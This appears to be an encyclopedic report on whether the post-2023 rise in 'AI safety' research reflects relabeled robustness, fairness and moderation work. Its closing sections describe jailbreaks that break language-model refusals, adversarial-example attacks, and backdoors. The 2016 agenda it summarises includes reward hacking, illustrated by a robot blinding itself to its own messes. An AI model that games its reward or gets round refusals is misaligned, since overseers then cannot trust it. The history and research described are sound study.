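# Relabeling of machine learning work as AI safety since 2023

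## What the label covers and how a count of it can grow

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers, companies and governments use the name differently. Some mean any effort to make an AI system reliable and fair in ordinary use. Others mean work on catastrophic risk, which mainly aims to prevent very large-scale harm, such as people losing control of a powerful system or a system helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands. Far more machine learning research has been called AI safety since 2023 than before. Part of the increase may be relabeling, which means presenting work as AI safety when its question and method are largely the same as in work that had another name. The evidence is mixed on how much of the increase relabeling explains.

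Two counts show how widely the meaning of "AI safety" varies. *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, an average of 7,500 a year. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. To produce that many articles, 1,100 people would each have had to write almost seven a year, and not everyone in the headcount writes papers. The field was also smaller in those years. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives about 300 people for 2022, which would mean 25 articles each that year. Most of the people who wrote the articles ETO counted must therefore be missing from the headcount.

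### Four kinds of older work

Robustness is how well a model keeps working on altered, unusual or hostile inputs. A speech recognizer trained on clear recordings may fail on a noisy street or with a strong accent, and may report high confidence in its wrong transcript. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used this example to illustrate a general problem, in which a model is trained on one distribution of data and is then used on a different one. The model should often do well on the new data, and it should detect when it is doing badly. Statisticians and machine learning researchers had worked on this for years as transfer learning, anomaly detection or covariate shift (the case where the inputs change but the relation between an input and its right answer does not). These older names still describe much of what now counts as safety. *AI Safety for Everyone*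 (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and one cluster of the literature featured random forests and support vector machines, which long predate the deep-learning boom.

Fairness researchers measure and try to reduce unequal treatment of groups by AI systems. A clear example is a credit-scoring program that turns down applicants of one race more often than equally creditworthy applicants of another. Before 2023 researchers called this work algorithmic fairness or algorithmic bias and usually classed it as AI ethics. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues gave it one line in a list of related problems, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes bias as historically marginal to the field. ETO nevertheless counts it as safety research. The definition ETO wrote for its classifier includes undesired bias and methods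 for building a specific notion of fairness into a system, but excludes theoretical argument about what fairness is. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety research.

Content moderation means detecting and removing harmful material. It began on online platforms, where a classifier might flag a threatening comment for deletion. A company that runs a chatbot can use much the same classifier to check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The work was earlier called content moderation, toxicity detection or hate-speech detection, and many platforms ran it from departments called "trust and safety", so the word "safety" was already attached to it in another sense. The 2016 agenda barely touches the subject. Amodei and colleagues come closest when they give an example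 of misplaced confidence on unfamiliar data, in which a language model produces offensive text while confident that nothing is wrong with it. By the time OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, the model itself did part of the moderation, and the company listed rejecting inappropriate requests among its abilities.

Capability evaluation is testing what a model can do. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real bug report from a software project and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. Before 2023 most people would have called this benchmarking, and it was used mainly to measure progress. A dangerous-capability evaluation works similarly but tests for abilities that could cause severe harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of research in the field, lists both kinds together. Its list of outputs includes WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass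 destruction, along with SWE-bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The survey calls such evaluations "a barometer for risk" and credits them with helping on none of what it terms the orthodox alignment problems. ETO's definition is broad and includes tests of AI systems in deployment, but an article that relies on benchmark gains to show its worth is less likely to qualify, so the definition can exclude work that specialists in the field count as their own.

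### From a research agenda to government institutes

In June 2016 "AI safety" was a phrase that people met mainly in arguments about superintelligent machines. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog dated 22 June, complained that most of the discussion so far had been hypothetical and speculative, and announced a paper meant to tie it to real machine learning research. The paper was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. They set out five problems, with an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate them:

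- The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it will find no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to act well although its owners can check its work only now and then (scalable oversight).
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift, which is robustness under another name).

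Much of the 2016 agenda drew on earlier work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a survey and taxonomy of 170 papers. Amodei and colleagues pointed to a large literature on robustness, risk-sensitivity and safe exploration, but found much less to review on side effects and reward hacking. So the paper that did most to make the name respectable among machine learning researchers both posed some fairly new problems and gathered older ones under a new heading. Researchers were therefore bringing established work into AI safety before 2023, and they were also widening its scope. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety more broadly than the 2016 agenda had, adding monitoring and systemic effects.

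OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to an account quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many staff, including some in safety roles, had not noticed the launch. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and questions about what such systems might do now had a mass audience.

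On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, was first author of the 2016 agenda, in which he and his colleagues wrote that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively. The 2023 statement, the most public document to come from an organization with "AI safety" in its name, was only about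 an extreme scenario.

Governments followed with money in the autumn. In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described Britain's £100 million taskforce as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). On 1 November the United States announced an AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, NIST. The two-day AI Safety Summit opened the same day at Bletchley Park in England, and on 2 November Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute under the same chair.

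The documents of that week use the word in both its senses. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union said that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy needed attention, and separately described "particular safety risks" from the most capable models, where they saw potential for catastrophic harm. The British and American institutes did not make this distinction, so from then on a fairness researcher who described her work as AI safety could cite two governments in support. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the British institute was to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), lists mitigating algorithmic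 discrimination among the American institute's tasks.

### Four reasons for a rising count

A yearly count of AI safety researchers can rise for four different reasons, which an invented research group can illustrate. The group's ten members have spent several years at a university studying how well road-sign classifiers work in fog, or when someone has put stickers on the sign to fool them. In 2022 they call this work "robustness", so a count of researchers who use the label "AI safety" includes none of them.

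Suppose the group wins a grant and hires four biologists, who have never worked on AI, to test whether a chatbot would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The original ten keep working on road signs. The count and the number of people doing catastrophic-risk work both rise by four.

The group could instead hire nobody and have four of its ten researchers switch from road signs to the virus tests. This is redirection, a real change in what researchers study that moves their work into AI safety. The count again rises by four, and the new catastrophic-risk work is just as real as if the biologists had done it, but only six people still work on road signs. The two cases are therefore the same for someone counting researchers who work on dangerous viruses, but not for someone asking whether machine learning as a whole has gained researchers.

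With relabeling, all ten continue their current work but add a sentence about AI safety to the introduction of each paper and put the phrase on their website. The count rises by ten, more than twice the rise from hiring or redirection, but no more people work on catastrophic risk. The group isn't necessarily misleading anyone. By ETO's definition, which expressly includes adversarial inputs and distribution shift, its members were already AI safety researchers before they adopted the label.

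The group may also change nothing, including its website and introductions. Its ten researchers will still enter the total if the person counting stops searching for the phrase and adopts a definition that includes robustness.

A wider definition of AI safety makes the field look larger but can make its growth look slower. Suppose narrowly defined safety papers rise from 100 a year to 300, while papers in the older fields of robustness and fairness rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The narrow count triples, but a broad count covering both only about doubles, from 1,100 to 2,300. The broad definition inflates growth only when someone compares an early narrow figure with a late broad one, here 100 with 2,300, and reports a 23-fold rise. Relabeling, by contrast, inflates growth in any count based on the label, because the count includes relabeled papers in later years but misses their equivalents in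 earlier ones.

Real groups will seldom fit neatly into one case. The road-sign researchers might adapt their sticker attack to an AI agent that reads web pages, hiding an instruction in a page instead of putting a sticker on a sign. They would be applying an old method to a question that is at least partly new. Whether that is relabeling or redirection depends on how much the question has changed, which a reader can judge only by reading the paper.

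### What the count means for neglectedness

People deciding where to give money or build a career often ask how neglected a problem is, because they expect an extra person to achieve more where few are already working. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, the charity 80,000 Hours compares the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organization, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. It concludes that the most serious risks from AI are severely neglected.

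Counting relabeled work can make a funder underestimate the value of adding another researcher. Suppose that total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so that each doubling of the workforce brings the same gain. The contribution of one more person is then inversely proportional to the size of the workforce. If the workforce on catastrophic risk grew from 300 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, an extra person in 2025 would contribute about 27 percent as much as one in 2022. If half of the 800 newcomers were in relabeled road-sign groups, the true workforce would be 700 and an extra person would contribute about 43 percent as much. A funder who relied on the larger count would think the field more crowded than it was, and might move money elsewhere too soon. If all 800 were researchers who had switched to work on catastrophic risk, the larger count would be correct and the funder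 would be right about how crowded the field was.

A count based on the label can also be too low. 80,000 Hours suspects this of the 1,100 figure, because it covers only organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It puts the number of people focused on the most important risks at a few thousand. If the number is 3,000, an extra person adds little more than a third of the value that the published headcount implies.

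## Disputes over what "safety" means in AI

Whether the road-sign group counts as doing AI safety can depend solely on how "safety" is defined. Scholars who have examined how researchers, companies and governments use the word disagree about which meaning came first. This matters to the charge of relabeling because work has been relabeled only if it had a different name before.

### Concept creep

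In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain the widening use of "safety" as "concept creep", a term from psychology that Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. People later applied the word to new kinds of behavior, such as abuse online and among adults at work (horizontal creep), and to milder acts that were neither intentional nor repeated (vertical creep).

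Fearnley and Habli measure creep in the meaning of "safety" from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. A system is safe under this definition if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the acceptable level differs between industries. Harm to health means mainly death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. A car whose brakes fail on one trip in a thousand is unsafe by this definition, but a hiring program is not unsafe merely because it turns down qualified women, though that may be unjust and illegal.

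They find two main horizontal extensions. One is systemic injustice, which includes biased decisions and damage to democratic institutions. The other is existential risk, the possibility that highly advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. On their baseline, existential risk is a later addition, like bias. Someone who accuses fairness researchers of taking the word "safety" from catastrophic-risk researchers therefore has to explain why catastrophic-risk researchers were entitled to take it from engineers.

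Vertical creep, the extension of a term to milder cases, has lowered the threshold for what counts as harm to health. Researchers now count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot as safety problems, and some want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because they affect users' well-being. The term "safety" has thus expanded to include fairness research, which addresses a new kind of harm, and much content moderation, which addresses milder harm.

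Fearnley and Habli's treatment of existential risk is open to question, because an engineered pandemic that killed millions would harm human health, which has always been part of the baseline. They reply in effect that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and concerns systems that do not yet exist. That reply fits fears about loss of control better than fears that a current chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Their method is also limited because it compares what engineers mean by safety with what people in AI mean by it, so some of the difference may be between the two communities rather than a change over time. They support each extension with chosen examples, which show that a usage exists but not how common it is.

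They list good and bad effects of the expansion but decline to judge it overall. A broad concept encourages developers to look for many kinds of harm and to notice how they interact. It also pushes developers to specify which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe. But it has set factions within the field against each other and blurred the line between safety, ethics and governance. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point, saying that nobody expects the American agency that protects workers from physical injury to also prevent discrimination or save the jobs of people who are laid off.

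### A systematic review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also trace AI safety back to engineering, but they start from published research. They searched two indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or that applied only to one narrow use, which left about one in seven.

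The two authors sorted the remaining papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring, which includes work on opaque models, and misspecified systems, whose designers misjudged what the system was for. Work on goals that conflict with human preferences came fourth. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained mathematical work on whether an agent would let people correct it or would tamper with its own reward, along with the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

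The method partly determines this ranking. A search for words beginning with "robust" will return many robustness papers, whatever their authors call their field. The review also leaves out most preprints and all discussion on specialist forums, where much catastrophic-risk research first appears. The search closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it doesn't cover what researchers called their work during the boom that followed. The review does establish that a large peer-reviewed literature on reliable AI existed by then, and that two scholars who read it judged it to be AI safety, though many of the researchers who wrote it may never have used the phrase.

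From this literature Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad field. Work on keeping a learning agent within set limits resembles control theory, work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity. They see AI safety as the latest branch of a tradition that includes aviation and medicine. They also name three drawbacks of tying the field to existential risk:

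- Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel shut out.
- The public may come to think that safety is only about extreme scenarios.
- People who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures in general.

They add that they do not want to diminish research on existential risk.

*What Is AI Safety?* argues on philosophical grounds for a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper contrasts this "Safety Conception" with an "Engineering Conception", which treats the field as a largely technical branch of safety engineering and would exclude some projects that the Safety Conception includes. Under the Safety Conception, a method's history is irrelevant, so a fairness test from 2015 was already AI safety then if its inventors meant it to reduce harm, even if nobody called it that.

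### Complaints that the definition is too narrow

Other critics focus on people whom AI systems have already harmed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that automated social services and hiring algorithms were hurting poor people, women and racial minorities long before generative AI became common. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote in a 2023 *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?", that companies and governments use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy. They argued that making AI safe includes protecting those values.

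In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) extend the complaint to the rules AI companies write for themselves. Most of these frameworks require a company to act when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape control. Few include a comparable trigger for a model that disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions because they cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro conclude that the distinction between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

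Their survey of conference papers lends some support to the first half of that claim. They acknowledge that their definitions place most work on social bias under ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Only 3 of 254 papers on race described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others were about safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. But the survey did not measure how severe any harm was, so it cannot rule out that severity affects which harms researchers classify as safety issues.

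The complaint also fits some uses of "safety" better than others. According to *Brainrot* (2026), an analysis of what generative AI companies and technical researchers prioritize, discrimination and hate speech have been a primary safety concern from the start of these systems' development. Both findings can be true, because a company can train its chatbot to avoid slurs and call that safety while reserving its strictest rules for catastrophic risks.

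Most researchers do not take part in the argument. The systematic review *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores put 95.4 percent of the papers in a category labeled "disengagement" and only 32 papers in the most hostile one. The two fields nevertheless shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. So a rising number of safety papers on fairness does not necessarily mean that the two fields have merged, or that their researchers read each other's work.

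### The case for a narrow definition

People who work on catastrophic risk have a practical reason to want a narrow definition of "AI safety". If the term covers every attempt to make software reliable and fair, a minister who hears that thousands of safety papers appear each year may conclude that plenty of people are working to prevent the worst outcomes. Some of the best evidence that this worry is justified comes from Silva and Oduro, who are critics of this camp. They used a narrow definition, yet only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers they found dealt mainly with controlling uncooperative models, deception by models, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk.

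Another argument concerns scale. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer in 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". His argument depends not only on how bad extinction would be, but also on whether it is likely enough, and preventable enough, to justify spending the next dollar on it rather than on fixing a discriminatory system already in use. Even if both conditions hold, the argument shows only that extinction risk should take priority, and lower-priority problems can still be safety problems.

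Researchers can define AI safety broadly and still report catastrophic-risk work separately, as a health ministry reports cancer research separately from the rest of medicine. Separate reporting would cause none of the three drawbacks that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name. The practical objection to a broad definition is strongest when an author gives a single total and lets readers assume that all of it addresses the risk they have in mind.

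### How companies use the word

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed 75 public safety documents from three large chatbot makers using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language establishes authority. In these documents, the companies spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for a failure. The companies also presented risk as broad, urgent and to be managed through constant monitoring and gradual release. De and colleagues argue that this framing makes companies look like responsible stewards and limits outside oversight. Their own definition of safety includes equal access, transparency and accountability, so a reader who prefers the engineers' definition might judge the documents differently.

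*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. These are raw totals, so part of the rise may come from OpenAI publishing more or longer articles. "Ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year.

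Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a vocabulary of safety and alignment. But in their counts of words on OpenAI's website, "ethics" appeared at most twice a year before 2023, so there was very little ethics vocabulary on the site for "safety" to replace. OpenAI may have renamed old activities "safety", but if so it had not been calling them ethics in public. The company's own tags are not a reliable guide either, since it first tagged its 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and later as "Safety" alone.

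### Engineering words without engineering standards

Some safety engineers accuse AI developers, including those who work on catastrophic risk, of misusing the word "safety." In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that developers confuse safety with alignment, which means making a system pursue human goals and values. Engineers treat what people want from a system as a requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm the system may do even while it meets its requirements.

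She gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car could move into the correct lane every time and still cause crashes. Similarly, a chatbot could do exactly what its makers intended and harm people because the intention was bad or incomplete.

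Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use the term "safety revisionism" for the way AI work has changed the meaning of established terms. One example is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Engineers first need a threshold for acceptable risk, which Khlaaf and Myers West think society has to choose. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. The safety case then has to show that the system stays within the limit. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to set targets, and other AI safety researchers make claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without attaching a probability. The meaning of "red-teaming"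 has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a staged attack, while in AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

Developers have taken an established name, "safety case", and applied it to a different method, which is close to the reverse of relabeling. The consequences are also more serious, because a military buyer or regulator who knows what a safety case normally proves may trust a system that nobody has tested to that standard.

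The engineers' standard is hard to apply to general-purpose models, though. It requires a defined setting, and people use one chatbot for homework, medical questions and computer code. Khlaaf accepts that the number of possible uses makes overall risk intractable to assess, and proposes that developers first specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. By that standard, almost nothing that chatbot companies publish about their models would count as safety. The reply also calls it a misunderstanding to treat model reliability as safety, whereas the systematic review treats work on reliability as a natural part of safety. Appealing to engineering therefore does not settle whether robustness research counts as safety work.

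### Who had the word first

Engineers have the oldest claim to the term "safety." Britain's nuclear industry was using safety cases more than sixty years ago, and an engineering journal printed an article titled "Safe AI—is this possible?" in 1995. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as its short form, a name that borrowed from the older engineering field. Journalists often start the history later. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) describes an original agenda of preventing a machine from destroying civilization in pursuit of some trivial goal, with concerns about biased algorithms added afterwards.

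Whether a piece of work counts as relabeled depends on which of these histories one accepts. The table applies four starting points to three pieces of work discussed earlier in this report.

| Whose meaning comes first | Road-sign classifier in fog | Bias in credit scoring | Test for help with a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | Safety, if tied to the risk of crashes in a given vehicle | A later addition | A familiar harm, but usually no agreed risk threshold |
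| People worried about superintelligent machines | Older reliability work under a new name | Ethics under a new name | A close relative of the original concern |
| The 2016 research agenda | One of its five problems | A related problem, mentioned in one line | Misuse, so outside an agenda about accidents |
| Anyone who aims to reduce harm from AI | Safety all along, if that was the aim | Safety all along, if that was the aim | Safety |

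Only the second row supports the charge against robustness research, and critics of relabeling usually have that history in mind. A researcher who has worked on road signs since 2015 can cite the first or third row to deny that she borrowed the term. Growth can be estimated without settling this dispute, as long as the same definition is applied to every year.

Researchers can also stop calling their work safety. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, whose author wrote a doctoral thesis in the field in 2021, recounts how one researcher claimed to do alignment but "not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. A count of papers that mention safety would miss this researcher, even if the work had not changed.

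Word counts can mislead when a word's meaning changes. Wilfley and colleagues found "policy" 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, but the word mostly meant the rule by which a trained agent chooses its next action in 2017, and mostly meant usage rules and regulation by 2024. They noticed the change by reading the surrounding phrases. They could not learn from those phrases what work OpenAI's staff did, and they call for research that compares the company's statements with its practice. Similarly, counting words in a laboratory's papers can show that the introductions changed, but not whether the experiments did.

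## How robustness, fairness and content moderation work came to be called safety

Comparing the research questions, methods and stated motivations of papers from before and after 2023 shows whether researchers changed their experiments along with their introductions. The results differ between robustness, fairness and content moderation, and within robustness they differ between work on images and work on language models.

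### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Researchers at Google and several universities found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) that they could make an image classifier fail by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They searched for the small change that most increased the network's error. After such changes, the network confidently classified a school bus and a fluffy white dog as ostriches. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

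Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put a strict limit on the attacker. An image is a list x of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. The attacker adds a list of changes η, and no single change may exceed a small amount ε:

|ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

To find damaging changes within the limit, they worked out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error, and then moved every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

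η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J measures how each pixel affects the error, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that the attack works because many small changes add up. Suppose part of a network adds up 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight whose average size is 0.01. If every pixel moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 7, which may be enough to change the label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

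They also tested the attack on handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25, which left the digits easy for people to read. One type of network misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training the same type of network on both altered and ordinary digits cut its error on altered digits to 17.9 percent. This method, adversarial training, also reduced one network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. Their stated aims were to understand a blind spot in training methods and to make networks more accurate.

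*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) restated the problem as a contest. The attacker picks the allowed change that makes the error largest, and training picks the parameters that make this worst-case error smallest:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed η of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

E is the average over the training images. Formulas like this have long been used in robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They also let researchers compare defenses fairly, because everyone can measure accuracy against the same ε.

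Researchers argued over how to label work on adversarial robustness well before anyone accused it of borrowing the word "safety". Many justified defenses against tiny changes to a model's input as computer security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that this motive was weak under the usual rules for attackers, and suggested presenting such defenses as contributions to core machine learning instead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) kept security among the common reasons for the work but added a scientific one. An attacker can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy scores don't capture.

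### Robustness in the safety agendas of 2016 and 2021

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, was about accidents, so it gave deliberate attacks less prominence than distributional shift. It listed security against "a malicious adversary" among related problems, next to fairness. It also discussed adversarial examples as a form of reward hacking. If a robot gets its reward from a neural network, the robot may find inputs that the network scores highly by mistake, which makes the AI system itself the attacker. The paper suggested adversarial training as a partial defense.

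Deliberate attacks moved to the center five years later. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. This is the agenda that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* credits with widening the scope of safety. It has four parts:

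- Robustness covers resistance to attackers and to rare, extreme events, such as the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.
- Monitoring covers the detection of misuse, unreliable predictions and hidden functions in a model.
- Alignment is about building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety uses machine learning against wider dangers in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

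Hendrycks and colleagues described robustness as a long-standing challenge, and much of their monitoring section also covered existing fields. These included anomaly detection and calibration, which checks that events a model gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted the older fields to change, and encouraged work on visible attacks and on attacks that the defender has not seen before. Researchers had concentrated on changes to an input that are too small to see, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. Someone who writes malicious software does not care whether the file closely resembles a harmless one, as long as the detector misses it. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

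A companion post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum explains that the agenda was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post includes that discussion and describes how future developers might train one AI system to earn high scores from another that stands in for human values. The system in training would attack the scoring system by looking for actions that score well without being good, so the scoring system would have to withstand such attacks. This extends the 2016 argument about reward hacking to much more powerful systems.

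The post rates adversarial robustness as highly important but gives it the lowest mark for neglectedness, because many researchers already worked on it. It lists help with building a safety community among the benefits of robustness research. The post also notes that people did not commonly associate research on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) with safety, and it describes an opportunity to steer that field toward existential risk. The program thus openly aimed to bring in established fields and then change what they studied.

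Surveys of AI safety research already included robustness before ChatGPT appeared. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted it in *AI safety*, a survey of publications up to 2019. Toner and Acharya (2022) did the same in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, nine months before ChatGPT. They used a map that groups papers by citations, and the largest group they found contained 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. Their robustness groups had hardly any papers from before 2014 and grew rapidly from around 2017.

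Robustness research on image classifiers has long been counted as AI safety, but mostly by people other than the researchers who did it. Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial inputs" and then accepted whole groups of related papers, so their total could include a paper that never mentioned safety. A researcher who first called her image work AI safety in 2024 did relabel it, even though a map of the field had included her since 2022.

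### From wrong labels to broken refusals

Chatbot developers train their models to be helpful but to refuse requests that could cause harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Early accounts of jailbreaks were mostly anecdotes about clever wording. Then researchers in adversarial machine learning began to study jailbreaks with the tools they had used on images.

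Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, set out to unify research on adversarial examples and alignment under the name "adversarial alignment". They looked for inputs that cause harmful behavior rather than a wrong label. One reason they gave was that even one successful attack might be devastating if, as some alignment researchers believe, an advanced model could threaten humanity's existence. The other was that existing models face practical security risks even if such advanced models never arrive.

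The harm in their experiments was much milder. They counted an output as toxic if it contained a word from a chosen list, because a computer can check that easily. Existing text attacks mostly failed against a model with safety training, but they also failed in cases where the team knew that a successful input existed, so the failures did not show that the model was robust. Models that also accept pictures were easy to manipulate with slightly altered images. This closely resembles the 2013 discovery, except that the altered images made the model produce a swear word instead of the label "ostrich".

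Attacks on language models' refusals have since moved further from their origins. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial research on classifiers with the later research on language models that grew out of it, and the table draws on that comparison.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | An output that someone judges harmful |
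| Typical limit on the attacker | No pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range | Usually none on the input, and some studies let the attacker retrain the model |
| Strongest attacks | Automated search guided by the gradient | Often the work of human experts |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on a fixed set of images | The opinion of people or of another language model |

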